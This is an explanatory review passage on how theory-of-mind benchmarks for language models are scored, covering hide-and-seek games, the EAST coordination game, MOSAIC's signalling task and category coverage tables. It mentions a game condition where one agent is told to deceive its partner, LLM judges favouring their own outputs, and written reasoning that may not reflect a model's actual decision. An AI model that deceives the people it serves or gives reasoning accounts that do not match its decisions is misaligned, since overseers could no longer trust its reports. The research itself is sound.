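In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, both players choose place 0 or place 1 at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ, and the hider's payoff is the reverse. A live match has 50 rounds.

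The main opponents are programs. Some have no beliefs about the tested model, such as a win-stay, lose-shift program, which repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. Three others, called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, predict what the model will choose and act on that prediction. ToM0 estimates how often the model picks each place. ToM1 assumes the model keeps such estimates about its opponent, and ToM2 reasons one level deeper. ToM1 and ToM2 therefore model the tested system in return, as Ma and colleagues' definition of symmetry requires. Because these opponents are programs, researchers can also look up what each one expects and how likely it is to choose each place.

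Xie and colleagues divide the model's task into steps. The model uses the history of past rounds to forecast the opponent's next choice, the forecast determines the best response, and the model's own choice then produces a payoff.

Suppose the model is hiding, and the opponent thinks there is a 70% chance that it will choose place 1. The opponent therefore looks there with a probability of, say, 0.8. The model forecasts this probability as 0.55, based on the history. Since the forecast is above one half, the model chooses place 0, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 (a gain of 1 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 1 with probability 0.2). This is the best choice available, even though the forecast was poor, with a squared error of 0.0625. A forecast of 0.45 would have led the model to choose place 1, with an expected payoff of −0.6. Forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same choice, so payoff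 doesn't show whether the model has a vague hunch about the opponent or an accurate understanding of it.

Matches against the programs without beliefs show how much a model can win by spotting a habit. When it reasoned before answering, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, averaged +43.9 points per match as a hider against the win-stay, lose-shift program, but −1.8 against ToM2. The first result alone might suggest that the model understands its opponent very well.

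Scores near zero are also ambiguous, because a player that flips a coin averages zero against any opponent. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on good moves from recorded games. Its average score against ToM2 rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as a seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as a hider, but it may just have become harder to predict. A version trained to write out both its predictions and its moves also played better than before, but on six short recorded matches its forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting 0.5.

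A model can also fail to respond correctly to its own prediction, as happened in Riemer and colleagues' games. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named the right response to its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as a seeker. After a later round of training that rewarded accurate predictions and consistent answers, its stated predictions, responses and moves agreed more than 99% of the time, but the predictions were still worse than always predicting 0.5. Failing to use a prediction and acting on a bad one both lower the payoff, but they need different remedies.

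#### Supplying the opponent's true beliefs

To separate inferring a belief from using it, Xie and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 54 decisions from six recorded matches. The model chose the best action in 36 (66.7%) when it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and in 52 (96.3%) when the researchers supplied the opponent's true belief. Beliefs copied from other matches led to worse choices than the true ones, so GPT-5.4 was responding to the content of the belief and not just to the presence of an extra number in the prompt.

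This suggests that GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring beliefs than using them, but using them is very easy in this game. A seeker looks where it expects the model to hide, and a hider avoids the place it expects the model to search, so in both roles the model should choose the place that the opponent doesn't expect. A model could follow that rule without considering why the opponent expects anything, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule might be enough. The sample is also small, and its 54 decisions are not independent because nine came from each match. The size of the improvement could be quite different in other matches.

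The evidence that GPT-5.4 infers beliefs badly is mixed. In 24 other matches, its reports of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the error from always guessing 0.5. But that guess's error of 0.013 implies that the true beliefs were typically only about 0.11 away from 0.5, so the measure penalises exaggeration heavily. If the true belief is 0.6, for example, a report of 0.8 has four times the squared error of a 0.5 guess, even though it points to the right choice.

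Another predictor forecast the opponents' moves from the same histories with about a third of GPT-5.4's error (0.019 compared with 0.059), which is better evidence that GPT-5.4 missed something. The comparison isn't equal, because this predictor had trained on other matches against the same kinds of opponent, but it shows that the histories contained useful information.

In the study, a technical limit also produced results that could be mistaken for a failure of reasoning. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the exact rules by which the opponents form their beliefs. The model returned a usable answer for 23 of 60 decisions when responses were limited to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), and for all 60 when the limit was four times as high.

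### Choosing the same word without talking

In hide-and-seek, each player benefits from surprising the other. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, instead test whether two models can meet each other's expectations in a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task (EAST). A Schelling point is a choice that stands out to people who have to coordinate without communicating. For instance, two strangers who must meet in a city might both go to the main railway station because each expects the other to think of it.

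Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, in random order. They win only if they choose the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers keep the words the same and vary who knows whose profession.

| Condition | Who knows what | Prescribed word | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
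| Symmetric | Each player knows the other's profession | Stitches | It relates to both professions and favours neither player |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon; the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, so the tailor must adapt |
| Zero Knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

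A model therefore can't succeed in every condition by always choosing the same kind of word. If it always picked the shared word, it would score 100% in the symmetric condition and 0% in the other two. Matched true-belief and false-belief stories serve the same purpose in text benchmarks.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of words, in three conditions and with three prompts, totalling 1,260 games. Under the three prompts, models had to just give a word, reason step by step, or think about what each player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, chose the prescribed word in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game. Most of the others did so in about 20% to 30% of asymmetric games. They usually failed because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know.

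In the Zero Knowledge condition, most models agreed on the prescribed word in 10% to 30% of games when the prompt directed them to consider what the players knew, and almost never with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that direction. Its difficulty resembles the SimpleToM results, where models predicted behaviour much better after a reminder of what the person knew.

These percentages are rough because each combination of model, condition and prompt has only ten games, so 10% to 30% means one to three successes. Two random choices would agree on the prescribed word about 6% of the time and on any word 25% of the time. Two of the ten sets are also nearly the same, since both pair a tailor with a surgeon and use "fabric", "scalpel" and either "stitches" or "stitch".

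#### Whether the prescribed word is the only rational choice

The players win if they both choose the same word, whatever it is, and neither could then do better by switching alone. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) explains that game theory doesn't predict which of several such outcomes the players will reach. They have to rely on what stands out, such as an option that is unlike all the others or one that is central to them.

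These two principles conflict in the Zero Knowledge condition. "Bicycle" is the odd one out, but "stitches" is the only word linked to both "fabric" and "scalpel". A player can see this from the list without knowing anyone's profession. Rocca and colleagues regard a choice of "stitches" here as arbitrary, and label any match on it accidental. But two players who chose it because it connects the other words would have won for a sensible reason. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, favoured central options in one of their two sets of questions, so a language model could plausibly use this strategy.

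List order creates a similar problem. The players aren't told that they see the words in different orders, so picking the first word might seem like a good way to coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often did this in Aharon and colleagues' tests, even after elaborate reasoning.

The prescribed answers are easier to defend in the other two conditions, though the asymmetric prompts have a gap. The surgeon learns that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but not whether the tailor is aware of the surgeon's ignorance, although Rocca and colleagues write that both players learn whether the other is aware of what they know. A surgeon who thought the tailor might be unaware of this ignorance would have some reason to consider "stitches".

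In the great majority of Zero Knowledge failures, at least one player chose the word for its own profession, which is still a mistake under either principle. For example, a tailor might pick "fabric" for a stranger who can't know about the tailoring. The low scores are therefore good evidence of a weakness in these models, but they probably understate how often the models made a reasonable choice. Rocca and colleagues plan to have pairs of people play the game, which would show which word people converge on.

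### Scoring the signals separately from the outcome

EAST gives players no way to signal to each other. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) introduced MOSAIC in August, and signalling is most of its task. Two agents share a simulated room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent, Marie, knows which box it is, but the other, the participant, doesn't. For ten rounds, they take turns moving, rotating and showing facial expressions, and they also talk in rounds three, six and nine. The box nearer to the participant then opens, or neither opens if they are equally near.

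In the cooperative mode Marie should help the participant, and in the competitive mode she should try to stop him finding the reward. The researchers also instruct her to reason at one of two levels. At level 0 she acts on her own preferences without considering how the participant will interpret her. At level 1 she tries to influence what he believes.

The outcome score is the share of trials that end as the condition predicts:

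score = (1/N) × Σ 1[p_i = y]

N is the number of trials, and p_i is +1 if the participant reaches the reward in trial i, −1 if he reaches the empty box and 0 if neither box opens. The bracketed term is 1 if the trial's outcome matches the prediction y and 0 otherwise. The prediction is −1 when Marie competes at level 1, because she should deceive the participant, and +1 in the other three conditions. It is +1 even when she competes at level 0, because she should reveal the reward's location by walking to the box she wants.

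If 50 trials end with the participant at the reward 20 times, at the empty box 15 times and undecided 15 times, the score is 0.40 for a prediction of +1 and 0.30 for a prediction of −1. Yan and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but this is right only if the participant always ends up nearer to one box. LLaVA-7B, for example, scored 0.00 in all four conditions because its agents barely moved, so its scores don't show how it reasons about others, even though they are far below 0.5.

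The score also depends on both Marie and the participant. It falls if the participant sees through her, even when she deceives well. Since the same model appears to play both parts, getting better at detecting lies could make it look worse at theory of mind.

#### Separate scores for sender and receiver

Yan and colleagues therefore score the signals as well. The movement and gaze scores run from −1, when Marie consistently indicates the empty box, to +1, when she consistently indicates the reward. The expression score is the share of rounds in which her face shows any feeling. A receiver score, also from −1 to +1, measures whether the participant's final choice matches the box that Marie's movement and gaze indicated.

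If Marie has a negative expression while looking at a box, the researchers score her gaze as pointing to the other box. This is plausible, but it assumes that the participant should interpret her expression the same way.

These scores can locate a problem that the outcome alone does not reveal. As sender, InternVL-14B moved and looked clearly towards the reward in the cooperative conditions, but its receiver score was near zero, so the failure came after the sender had signalled. Another check measures the share of trials in which a participant ends at their most-used box, because a participant who always goes to the same side will find a randomly placed reward about half the time. None of the 11 off-the-shelf vision-language models scored significantly above 0.5 on outcome in any condition.

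A low receiver score still doesn't prove that the participant misunderstood Marie. An agent can turn towards a box by naming it, but to walk there it must choose a direction such as "right forward". In one trial, the participant said he would go to the dark box, which was on his left, and then moved right. Marie made the same kind of mistake in another trial, walking towards the dark box when she meant to hint at the light one. The score also leaves out speech, so it can't distinguish a participant who ignored Marie's movements from one who listened to her answer and then took a wrong turn.

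Other errors come from the way the test presents information. In one trial, the researchers intended Marie's 50% preference for the participant to mean moderately friendly, but the model read it as neutral, so Marie stood still instead of helping. An outside observer would think Marie was uncooperative, although the model had misread the number.

One system, PCM-LLM, did well in all four conditions, scoring between 0.70 and 0.92. It is a hybrid with a separate component for modelling other agents. Yan and colleagues suggest that explicitly linking beliefs to actions may be enough for this task. But PCM-LLM also has a component for choosing movements, so it may have succeeded partly because it could walk to the right box. Giving the vision-language models the same movement component would test this.

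#### Removing the picture

Yan and colleagues tested whether two 8-billion-parameter models used the image by replacing it with a blank one. The outcome scores did not change consistently. For InternVL-8B, Marie's movement score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 in one cooperative condition and her gaze score from 0.12 to 0.54, which suggests that the image had been a distraction.

The blank image doesn't remove the visual information, though, because the prompt also lists the positions of both agents and both boxes, and the direction each agent faces. A model can play from these coordinates alone, so the test shows that the models didn't need the picture, but not that they couldn't have used it. Removing the coordinates and keeping the picture would be more informative. The outcome scores are also hard to compare. With the normal image, InternVL-8B scores 0.46 and 0.40 in the competitive conditions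 of this test, but 0.34 and 0.30 in the main results.

All the vision-language models in MOSAIC are open and have at most 14 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues left out larger and closed models because of cost and access, so we can infer very little about frontier models from the results.

### Using a language model to judge the reasoning

A matching word in EAST could be a coincidence, so Rocca and colleagues also examined the explanations the models wrote before choosing. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted these into four levels, from no mention of the other player to reasoning about what the other player thinks the model is thinking. It also checked whether the reasoning fitted the facts in the prompt, and looked for specific errors in games without a match. In the asymmetric condition, the most common errors were misjudging or ignoring what the other player knew.

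The four lead and senior researchers wrote ten example judgements for Gemini to follow, but they didn't measure how often its judgements matched people's on new cases. Even the examples are debatable. In one, the player chooses "bicycle" as the odd one out, but also writes that it must assume the other player is "a random agent". The researchers marked this reasoning as sound, although nobody can coordinate with a random agent.

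Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged its own explanations. Language models sometimes favour their own outputs over other models', a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even in judges that were using a rubric. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own work because the work is better.

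That objection partly holds here. Biased judging can't explain Gemini's lead in EAST, because the lead comes from matching words, which needs no judge. Bias could still have inflated the finding that only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, another Google model, reasoned coherently throughout. The lead raises a separate concern because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sets of words, and the prescribed answers therefore reflect its own associations between words.

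Even a perfectly accurate judge would see only what the model wrote, which may not be what produced the choice. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested how well judges can identify the important steps in written solutions to maths problems. They had a model restart its solution 50 times from each step and measured how much the step changed the model's chance of reaching the same answer. Two steps in which the model checked its work looked almost equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) raises the related concern that, in school maths, a correct answer with invalid reasoning is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

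EAST's explanations are much shorter than these solutions, so the results may not carry over in full. But the judge would assign the same label whether a sentence such as "the surgeon doesn't know who I am" decided the model's choice or had no effect on it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers test whether written reasoning reflects the model's decision process if they use it as evidence. In EAST, they could change the sentence to "the surgeon knows who I am", let the model continue and see whether it switches from "scalpel" to "stitches".

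### What each control can rule out

The controls in the three benchmarks address different alternative explanations, and each leaves at least one open.

| Control | Benchmark | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents with and without beliefs | Hide-and-seek | That wins against a simple habit show belief tracking | Whether a score near zero reflects insight or unpredictable play |
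| Forecasts scored apart from payoff | Hide-and-seek | That a lucky or well-guessed choice came from an accurate forecast | Whether an accurate forecast came from modelling beliefs or from patterns in past moves |
| True beliefs supplied | Hide-and-seek | That the model can't use a correct belief | Whether it does more than choose the unexpected place |
| Same words, different knowledge | EAST | That one fixed kind of word explains success | Whether another word was also reasonable |
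| Separate scores for sender and receiver | MOSAIC | That unclear signals explain every failure | Whether the receiver misread the signal or took a wrong turn |
| Check for a favourite box | MOSAIC | That a fixed preference explains the outcome | Whether some other habit does |
| Blank image | MOSAIC | That success depends on the picture | Whether the model could use the picture without coordinates |
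| Language model as judge | EAST | That every match followed written reasoning about the other player | Whether that reasoning produced the choice |

Hide-and-seek is the only test here in which researchers can attribute a result to one agent with much confidence, because they know exactly how the opponent works. EAST and MOSAIC pair a model with a copy of itself. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match each other's choices more often, because their answers are less varied. A high score in EAST may therefore partly reflect shared response patterns.

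Scripted partners would help in both MOSAIC and EAST. In MOSAIC, a scripted Marie could always walk to the reward, which would test the participant alone. The follower from the opening example who heeds 40% of clear signals would find the reward 70% of the time, and the one who heeds 90% would find it 95% of the time, which would distinguish the two pairs that both scored 68%. A run in which the participant already knows the reward's location would measure navigation alone. In EAST, a program that always picks the prescribed word could replace either player.

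Researchers also need a consistent way to handle unusable answers. Xie and colleagues replaced some with random moves and kept those rounds in the results, while Yan and colleagues left out models that couldn't produce the required format. Random moves can pull a good player's score towards zero, and leaving out models makes the remaining group look more capable. If researchers also report the share of unusable answers, as Xie and colleagues do for many of their tests, readers can judge how much of a loss could be due to formatting.

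## Which mental states are tested and which are missing

Even a well-controlled test covers only the mental states its designers chose. The hide-and-seek games measure how well a model tracks what an opponent expects, but a model could excel at them and still fail to recognize that a person is upset. Ma and colleagues (2023) and Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) marked which of the seven ATOMS categories each benchmark covers. Counting the benchmarks marked for each category shows roughly which mental states researchers have tested and which they have neglected.

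### Counts for the seven categories

| Mental state | 2023 table (21 benchmarks) | 2025 table (42 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 10 | 27 |
| Intention | 11 | 20 |
| Percepts | 5 | 12 |
| Desire | 4 | 9 |
| Emotion | 5 | 9 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 9 |
| Non-literal communication | 3 | 6 |

The 42 benchmarks in the 2025 table include the original 21. In both tables, the columns add up to more than the number of benchmarks because a benchmark can cover several categories. The average is about two, and OpenToM covers the most, with five of the seven.

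Most benchmarks test belief or intention. In 2023, 19 of 21 covered at least one of them, and in 2025, 39 of 42 did. The three exceptions in 2025 are SymmToM, which covers only knowledge; MSED, which uses images and text to test desires and emotions; and Loophole, which is about people who exploit the wording of a request. Belief and intention received 51% of the ticks in each table, so their share did not fall as the number of benchmarks doubled.

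Benchmarks probably test beliefs so often because the answers are easy to score. A program that generates a story about a marble being moved can work out where a character thinks the marble is, but it can't calculate whether a joke would hurt her. Researchers could also reuse the design of classic psychology experiments on false beliefs.

The counts for emotion and non-literal communication are low partly because of how the surveys chose their entries. Ma and colleagues point out that language researchers have studied both thoroughly, for example in dialogue systems, but rarely described the work as theory of mind. Someone who needs a sarcasm test will find many more than the six counted in the surveys. Knowledge and percepts don't seem to have a comparable literature, so the shortage of tests for them is more likely to be real.

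### Mental states by input, role and symmetry

The next table shows how many of the 42 benchmarks test each mental state with input other than text alone, with a system that Sarıtaş and colleagues mark as a physical or social interactor, and in a setting they mark as symmetric.

| Mental state | All | Input beyond text | Interactor | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Intention | 20 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
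| Percepts | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Desire | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Emotion | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Non-literal communication | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Belief is the most tested category overall, but 23 of its 27 benchmarks use only text. For beliefs of the second order and above, the share rises to 15 of 16, and the search-and-rescue game is the only exception. GridToM, which neither survey lists, has since added second-order questions about films.

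The three symmetric benchmarks in the 2023 table covered only intention, knowledge and percepts. SymmToM tested only knowledge, while MindCraft and CPA tested all three. No other benchmark in the table tested knowledge, so the table included no written-story test of who knows what. Only SymmToM made the tested system a participant, so no benchmark in the table tested whether a system could handle the beliefs, wants, feelings or jokes of a partner that was modelling it in return.

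Two later benchmarks filled most of the empty cells in the symmetric column. The search-and-rescue game added belief. NegotiationArena, in which language models bargain with each other by message, is marked as testing belief, intention, desire and emotion. It is also the first symmetric benchmark in these tables to use only text.

Those four ticks are weaker than they look. If a seller accepts a low price, it may have misjudged how much the buyer wanted the goods, or it may have judged correctly and bargained badly. The final price alone doesn't distinguish these, and it is even less informative about whether the seller noticed that the buyer was annoyed. NegotiationArena is also the only one of the 42 with a tick for desire or emotion in which the tested system clearly affects what happens next. The other interactors in those rows write or choose a response to a situation that then ends.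 (InterIntent, which uses the game Avalon, and RBC, a competition on a board, may also involve real play, although Sarıtaş and colleagues mark both as perceivers only.)

More recent work covers some of these cells better. Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek opponents have beliefs that researchers can look up, and EnactToM tests nested knowledge in a team. MOSAIC comes closest to testing non-literal communication in a symmetric setting, because Marie sometimes has to mislead the participant, and ATOMS includes lies told for personal advantage in that category. There is still no symmetric benchmark designed around sarcasm, white lies or social blunders. Characters in SOTOPIA can be sarcastic or tactful but don't have to be, so a model could finish a session without encountering either.

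The cell for non-literal communication beyond text is also nearly empty, which matters because people often signal sarcasm through tone of voice or facial expression. Its only entry is VisualBeliefs, a set of cartoons in which a character has a mistaken belief, and it is hard to explain why this counts as non-literal communication. MoMentS, which uses short films, is a much better candidate.

### Benchmarks that aim for breadth

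*ToMBench* (2024) was an early attempt to test many mental states in one test set. It has 2,860 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese, based on eight kinds of psychological task. Chen and colleagues' 2025 survey lists it as covering every ATOMS category except percepts. GPT-4 scored more than ten percentage points below people on the benchmark.

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, covered much more, with 46 kinds of task and 8,513 items. They adapted most of the tasks from psychology, invented four, and mapped them all to the seven categories and 36 narrower abilities. Each item has a short scene and questions with four options. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the scenes from detailed instructions, and 42 graduate students then answered and checked the items. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in different orders, so that a model wouldn't benefit from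 preferring, say, option A.

The evaluation covered 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The Llama 2 models averaged 45% to 55%, while the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. There is no separate human score for comparison. The answer key comes from the annotators' judgements, so a model's accuracy measures how often it agrees with them.

The averages hide large differences between categories. Most scores for emotion, desire and non-literal communication were between 80% and 95%, but the median for percepts was only about 20%. Guessing would score 25%, so the models tended to choose particular wrong answers. They may have described scenes from their own point of view instead of the character's, which is the mistake a percept test is supposed to catch.

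Average accuracy was 90% to 100% on most questions from task types that earlier benchmarks had used, but below 60% on a substantial share of questions from task types new to AI benchmarks. An impression that models had nearly mastered theory of mind would therefore have come largely from repeating the same few tasks.

#### Pictures, open answers and several turns

ToMBench and CogToM use text and multiple-choice questions. In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed both. They started from the theory-of-mind booklet, a set of illustrated stories that psychologists read to children, and used Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce 591 new stories with 1,976 questions and 844 pictures. People had to revise about two-thirds of the pictures to fix the image generator's mistakes.

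The model answers in its own words as the story unfolds. In one story, Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The race cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the toy he asked for was gone. Leo is sad, then opens the bag and is surprised. To explain his surprise, the model has to infer that Leo thought his mother had heard him, and so took her apology to be about the robot.

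After each answer, the model gets feedback, such as a reminder that the mother didn't hear. This makes the test more like a conversation with a child, but the model is still a passive perceiver because its answers don't change what happens to Leo. The feedback may make later questions easier, as reminders did in SimpleToM.

The table covers the 399 stories whose text contains all the necessary information, and gives the percentage of them in which every answer was correct. People and models also saw the pictures.

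| Main mental state in the story | People | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 81.0 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 47.1 |
| Belief | 84.4 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 63.8 |
| Emotion | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 90.5 |
| Intention | 66.7 | 95.2 | 85.7 | 47.6 |
| Desire | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 |
| Percepts | 87.5 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 28.6 |
| Belief and desire together | 25.0 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 4.8 |
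| Non-literal communication with emotion | 87.5 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 50.0 |
| Moral judgement with belief and knowledge | 77.3 | 90.5 | 67.9 | 3.6 |

The strongest models score higher than people overall, but this is weaker evidence of superhuman theory of mind than it seems, because Gemini was asked for puzzles suitable for children in the second year of school. Adults scored only 81% on them, probably losing marks for reasons other than a failure to understand minds. For example, Leo's story has five questions, two of which ask for an explanation, and someone who explains one correctly but too briefly could lose credit for the whole story.

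The human scores also appear to come from very few stories. Many are multiples of 12.5%, which would fit eight stories per category. The models seem to have been tested on only 21 stories in most of the narrower categories, so Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 differ by a single story on percepts. Adding the pictures made little difference overall, although Claude Opus 4.7's score on stories that combine belief and desire fell from 57.1% to 28.6%.

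### Targeted work on the thinner categories

The median score for percepts is 20% in CogToM, while scores in CoMMET are above 90%. Newer models account for some of the difference, but the benchmarks also test different skills. One CogToM task requires the model to work out how a scene looks from someone else's position. In a CoMMET story, a grandfather can't see the biggest apple on a tree because leaves are in the way, and the model must predict which apple he will pick when a child asks for "the big apple". The answer depends on which apples he can see, and finding it doesn't require rotating the scene.

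Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM (both 2024) test a third skill, working out what each character perceived. They take stories from ToMi and conversations from FANToM and add questions about this. To answer a belief question, a model has to work out who saw or heard an event and then infer what that person believes. The added questions test the first step separately. According to Sarıtaş and colleagues, models could do the first step but often failed at the second, and they made mistakes when given irrelevant information. PercepToM, a prompting method that leads the model through the steps in order, helps with these problems.

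The models could work out who perceived what in a written story when asked to, which complicates the idea that this is the hard part. They may not have done it when the question was about belief, which would also explain why SimToM's extra step helps.

EmoBench (2024) tests emotion with 400 hand-written questions in English and Chinese. Half ask what someone feels and why, and half ask for the most effective response to an emotional situation. The second half is useful because a model can identify grief and still say something tactless. But the model only picks a response from a list, so the grieving person never reacts to it.

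TactfulToM (2025) tests white lies in conversations. A white lie tests several mental states at once, because the liar knows something the listener doesn't, wants to protect the listener's feelings and expects to be believed. If Ben tells Clara he loved her terrible cake, a model should work out what Ben thinks of the cake, what Clara now believes and why Ben lied. Models did considerably worse than people. White lies are only one of six kinds of non-literal communication that ATOMS lists, alongside irony, humour, selfish lies, involuntary lies and social blunders.

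#### Six senses, all described in words

Most tests reduce perception to whether someone saw an event. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if what a person perceived is enough to change her mind. Its 2,415 items are adapted from BigToM and OpenToM stories, with added clues for six senses: sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and proprioception (awareness of one's body position and movement).

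One of them continues the story of Noor, the barista who thinks her pitcher contains oat milk. In one version she tastes almonds in the foam, so she should conclude that the pitcher contains almond milk. In another she sees a carton of almond milk nearby. The carton attracts attention, but it could be there for another customer, so the answer marked correct is that she still thinks the pitcher contains oat milk.

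The two clues differ in how strongly they favor almond milk. Suppose Noor is 95% sure that the pitcher contains oat milk, which is odds of 19 to 1. If a carton is three times as likely to be nearby when the pitcher contains almond milk, seeing one should lower the odds to 19 to 3, leaving her 86% sure of oat milk. If the taste is 100 times as likely with almond milk, it should lower the odds to 19 to 100, leaving her 16% sure.

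The table gives the best score from any of the 18 models when they answered directly. Each row's best score came from a different model. "With a distraction" means the story includes a second, misleading clue.

| Question | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Should the belief change? | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| What does the person believe now? | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Should the belief change? (with a distraction) | 90.8% | 80.5% |
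| What does the person believe now? (with a distraction) | 90.0% | 71.3% |

Models often treated a noticeable clue as enough to change a belief, so they had Noor change her mind as soon as she saw the carton. They distinguished her belief from the facts but gave her poor judgement about evidence, which is a different error from the one false-belief tests are designed to detect.

The answer key depends on where the benchmark draws the line between a weak clue and a sufficient one, and Noor's confidence can drop without her changing her mind. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their three annotators agreed with each other well but not perfectly. Only three computer science students provided the human scores. Most of the models are open, so the gap could be smaller for the strongest current systems. A classifier given only the wording of the clues did better than chance, so shortcuts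 may have helped some models.

MuSeToM also conveys all six senses through text, so its characters receive more kinds of evidence but the model does not. A model reads that the foam tastes of almonds, so it doesn't have to recognise the taste or know whether foam would carry it. Testing hearing properly would require sound. For instance, a model could be given a recording of speech in one room and asked whether somebody behind a closed door could have made out the words. None of the benchmarks in the two survey tables has an input category for sound.

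### Why a tick overstates coverage

A tick for emotion means that a benchmark asks about feelings in some way. The ATOMS category contains at least seven separate abilities, which include understanding typical, atypical, mixed, hidden and morally charged feelings. A girl who has wanted a bicycle for months gets one for her birthday, and almost any model can predict that she is happy. The other abilities need different stories:

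- **Hidden:** She gets a jumper instead, smiles and thanks her grandmother, but is disappointed.
- **Mixed:** The bicycle belonged to her brother, who has just left home. She is pleased to have it and misses him.
- **Atypical:** She bursts into tears when she sees the bicycle, because she broke her arm on the last one.

A model that has learned to associate presents with happiness would pass the typical story and fail the other three. A benchmark with only typical stories would still get the same tick as one that covered all four.

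The emotion task in the grid-world pilot by Ma and colleagues is mostly a test of percepts. A red agent pushes a yellow one into water and later approaches a white one. The white agent should be frightened if it saw the push and have no strong feeling if it didn't, so the feeling is obvious once the model knows what the white agent saw.

In CogToM, scores for the same mental state could vary widely with the ability tested. For desire, models averaged about 95% on questions about a person who wants several things, but about 60% on the yummy-yucky task, in which someone else's taste in food differs from one's own. Llama 2 7B scored below 20% on that task. For knowledge, models averaged over 70% at judging what a reader would know, but about 50% on a task inspired by the story of the blind men and the elephant. In that task, someone relies on a single sense and reaches the wrong conclusion about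 an object. A benchmark could use either task in a pair and count as testing that mental state, but the two tasks would give very different impressions of the same models.

Ticks can also understate what a benchmark requires. Every belief question in FANToM depends on who heard which part of the conversation, but FANToM has no tick for percepts. Percept-FANToM uses the same conversations and has one because it asks about perception explicitly. ToMnet had to learn which objects each agent preferred and how far each agent could see, but it has ticks only for belief and intention. BigToM's ticks instead overstate what it requires, since it has one for second-order belief although the questions described by Gandhi and colleagues concern one person's belief about the world. Because there are errors in both directions, a difference of one or two in the counts means very little, but the gap between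 27 and 6 is too large to come from labelling mistakes.

### What the seven categories leave out

ATOMS has become the standard way to organise this field. *Artificial theory of mind in large language models* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a review in a psychology journal, sorts studies of language models into the same columns Ma and colleagues used. But Beaudoin and colleagues developed the scheme to classify tests for children up to the age of five. Ma and colleagues chose it partly because these tests have simple set-ups that are easy to compare and avoid complicated physical and social interaction.

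That is a sensible starting point for building tests, but it is too limited for testing systems that advise adults. An adult at work may need to realise that "I'm happy to take another look" means a colleague disagrees, that he won't say so in front of his manager, and that the manager knows this. Each part of this fits into an ATOMS category, but no category covers reputation, status or what a whole group takes for granted. CoMMET's stories about moral blame also fall outside the seven categories, so CoMMET adds one for them.

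ATOMS classifies mental states but not how they change. DynToM tests changes across five scenes and MuSeToM tests a single revision, but a conventional table would list both only as tests of belief and perhaps a few other states. Assistants that remember earlier conversations will also have to notice when a user's wishes from last month no longer apply, and none of the benchmarks covered here spans that much time.

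Most AI benchmarks also don't test whether a system can attribute mental states to itself. The search-and-rescue game and CPA are exceptions, since both include questions about what a player itself knows or lacks. CoMMET comes close to testing self-attribution in one story, which includes a question about whether the model prefers an apple or chocolate, followed by the statement that Sam likes the other one. Either answer is accepted, because there is no fact about the model's preference to check it against.

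A model's knowledge is easier to check than its taste. Researchers could give a model a set of documents with one fact removed, ask whether it knows that fact, and then test whether it can answer a question about the fact. A model that misjudges its own knowledge would be a poor teammate, since it wouldn't ask for information it lacks.

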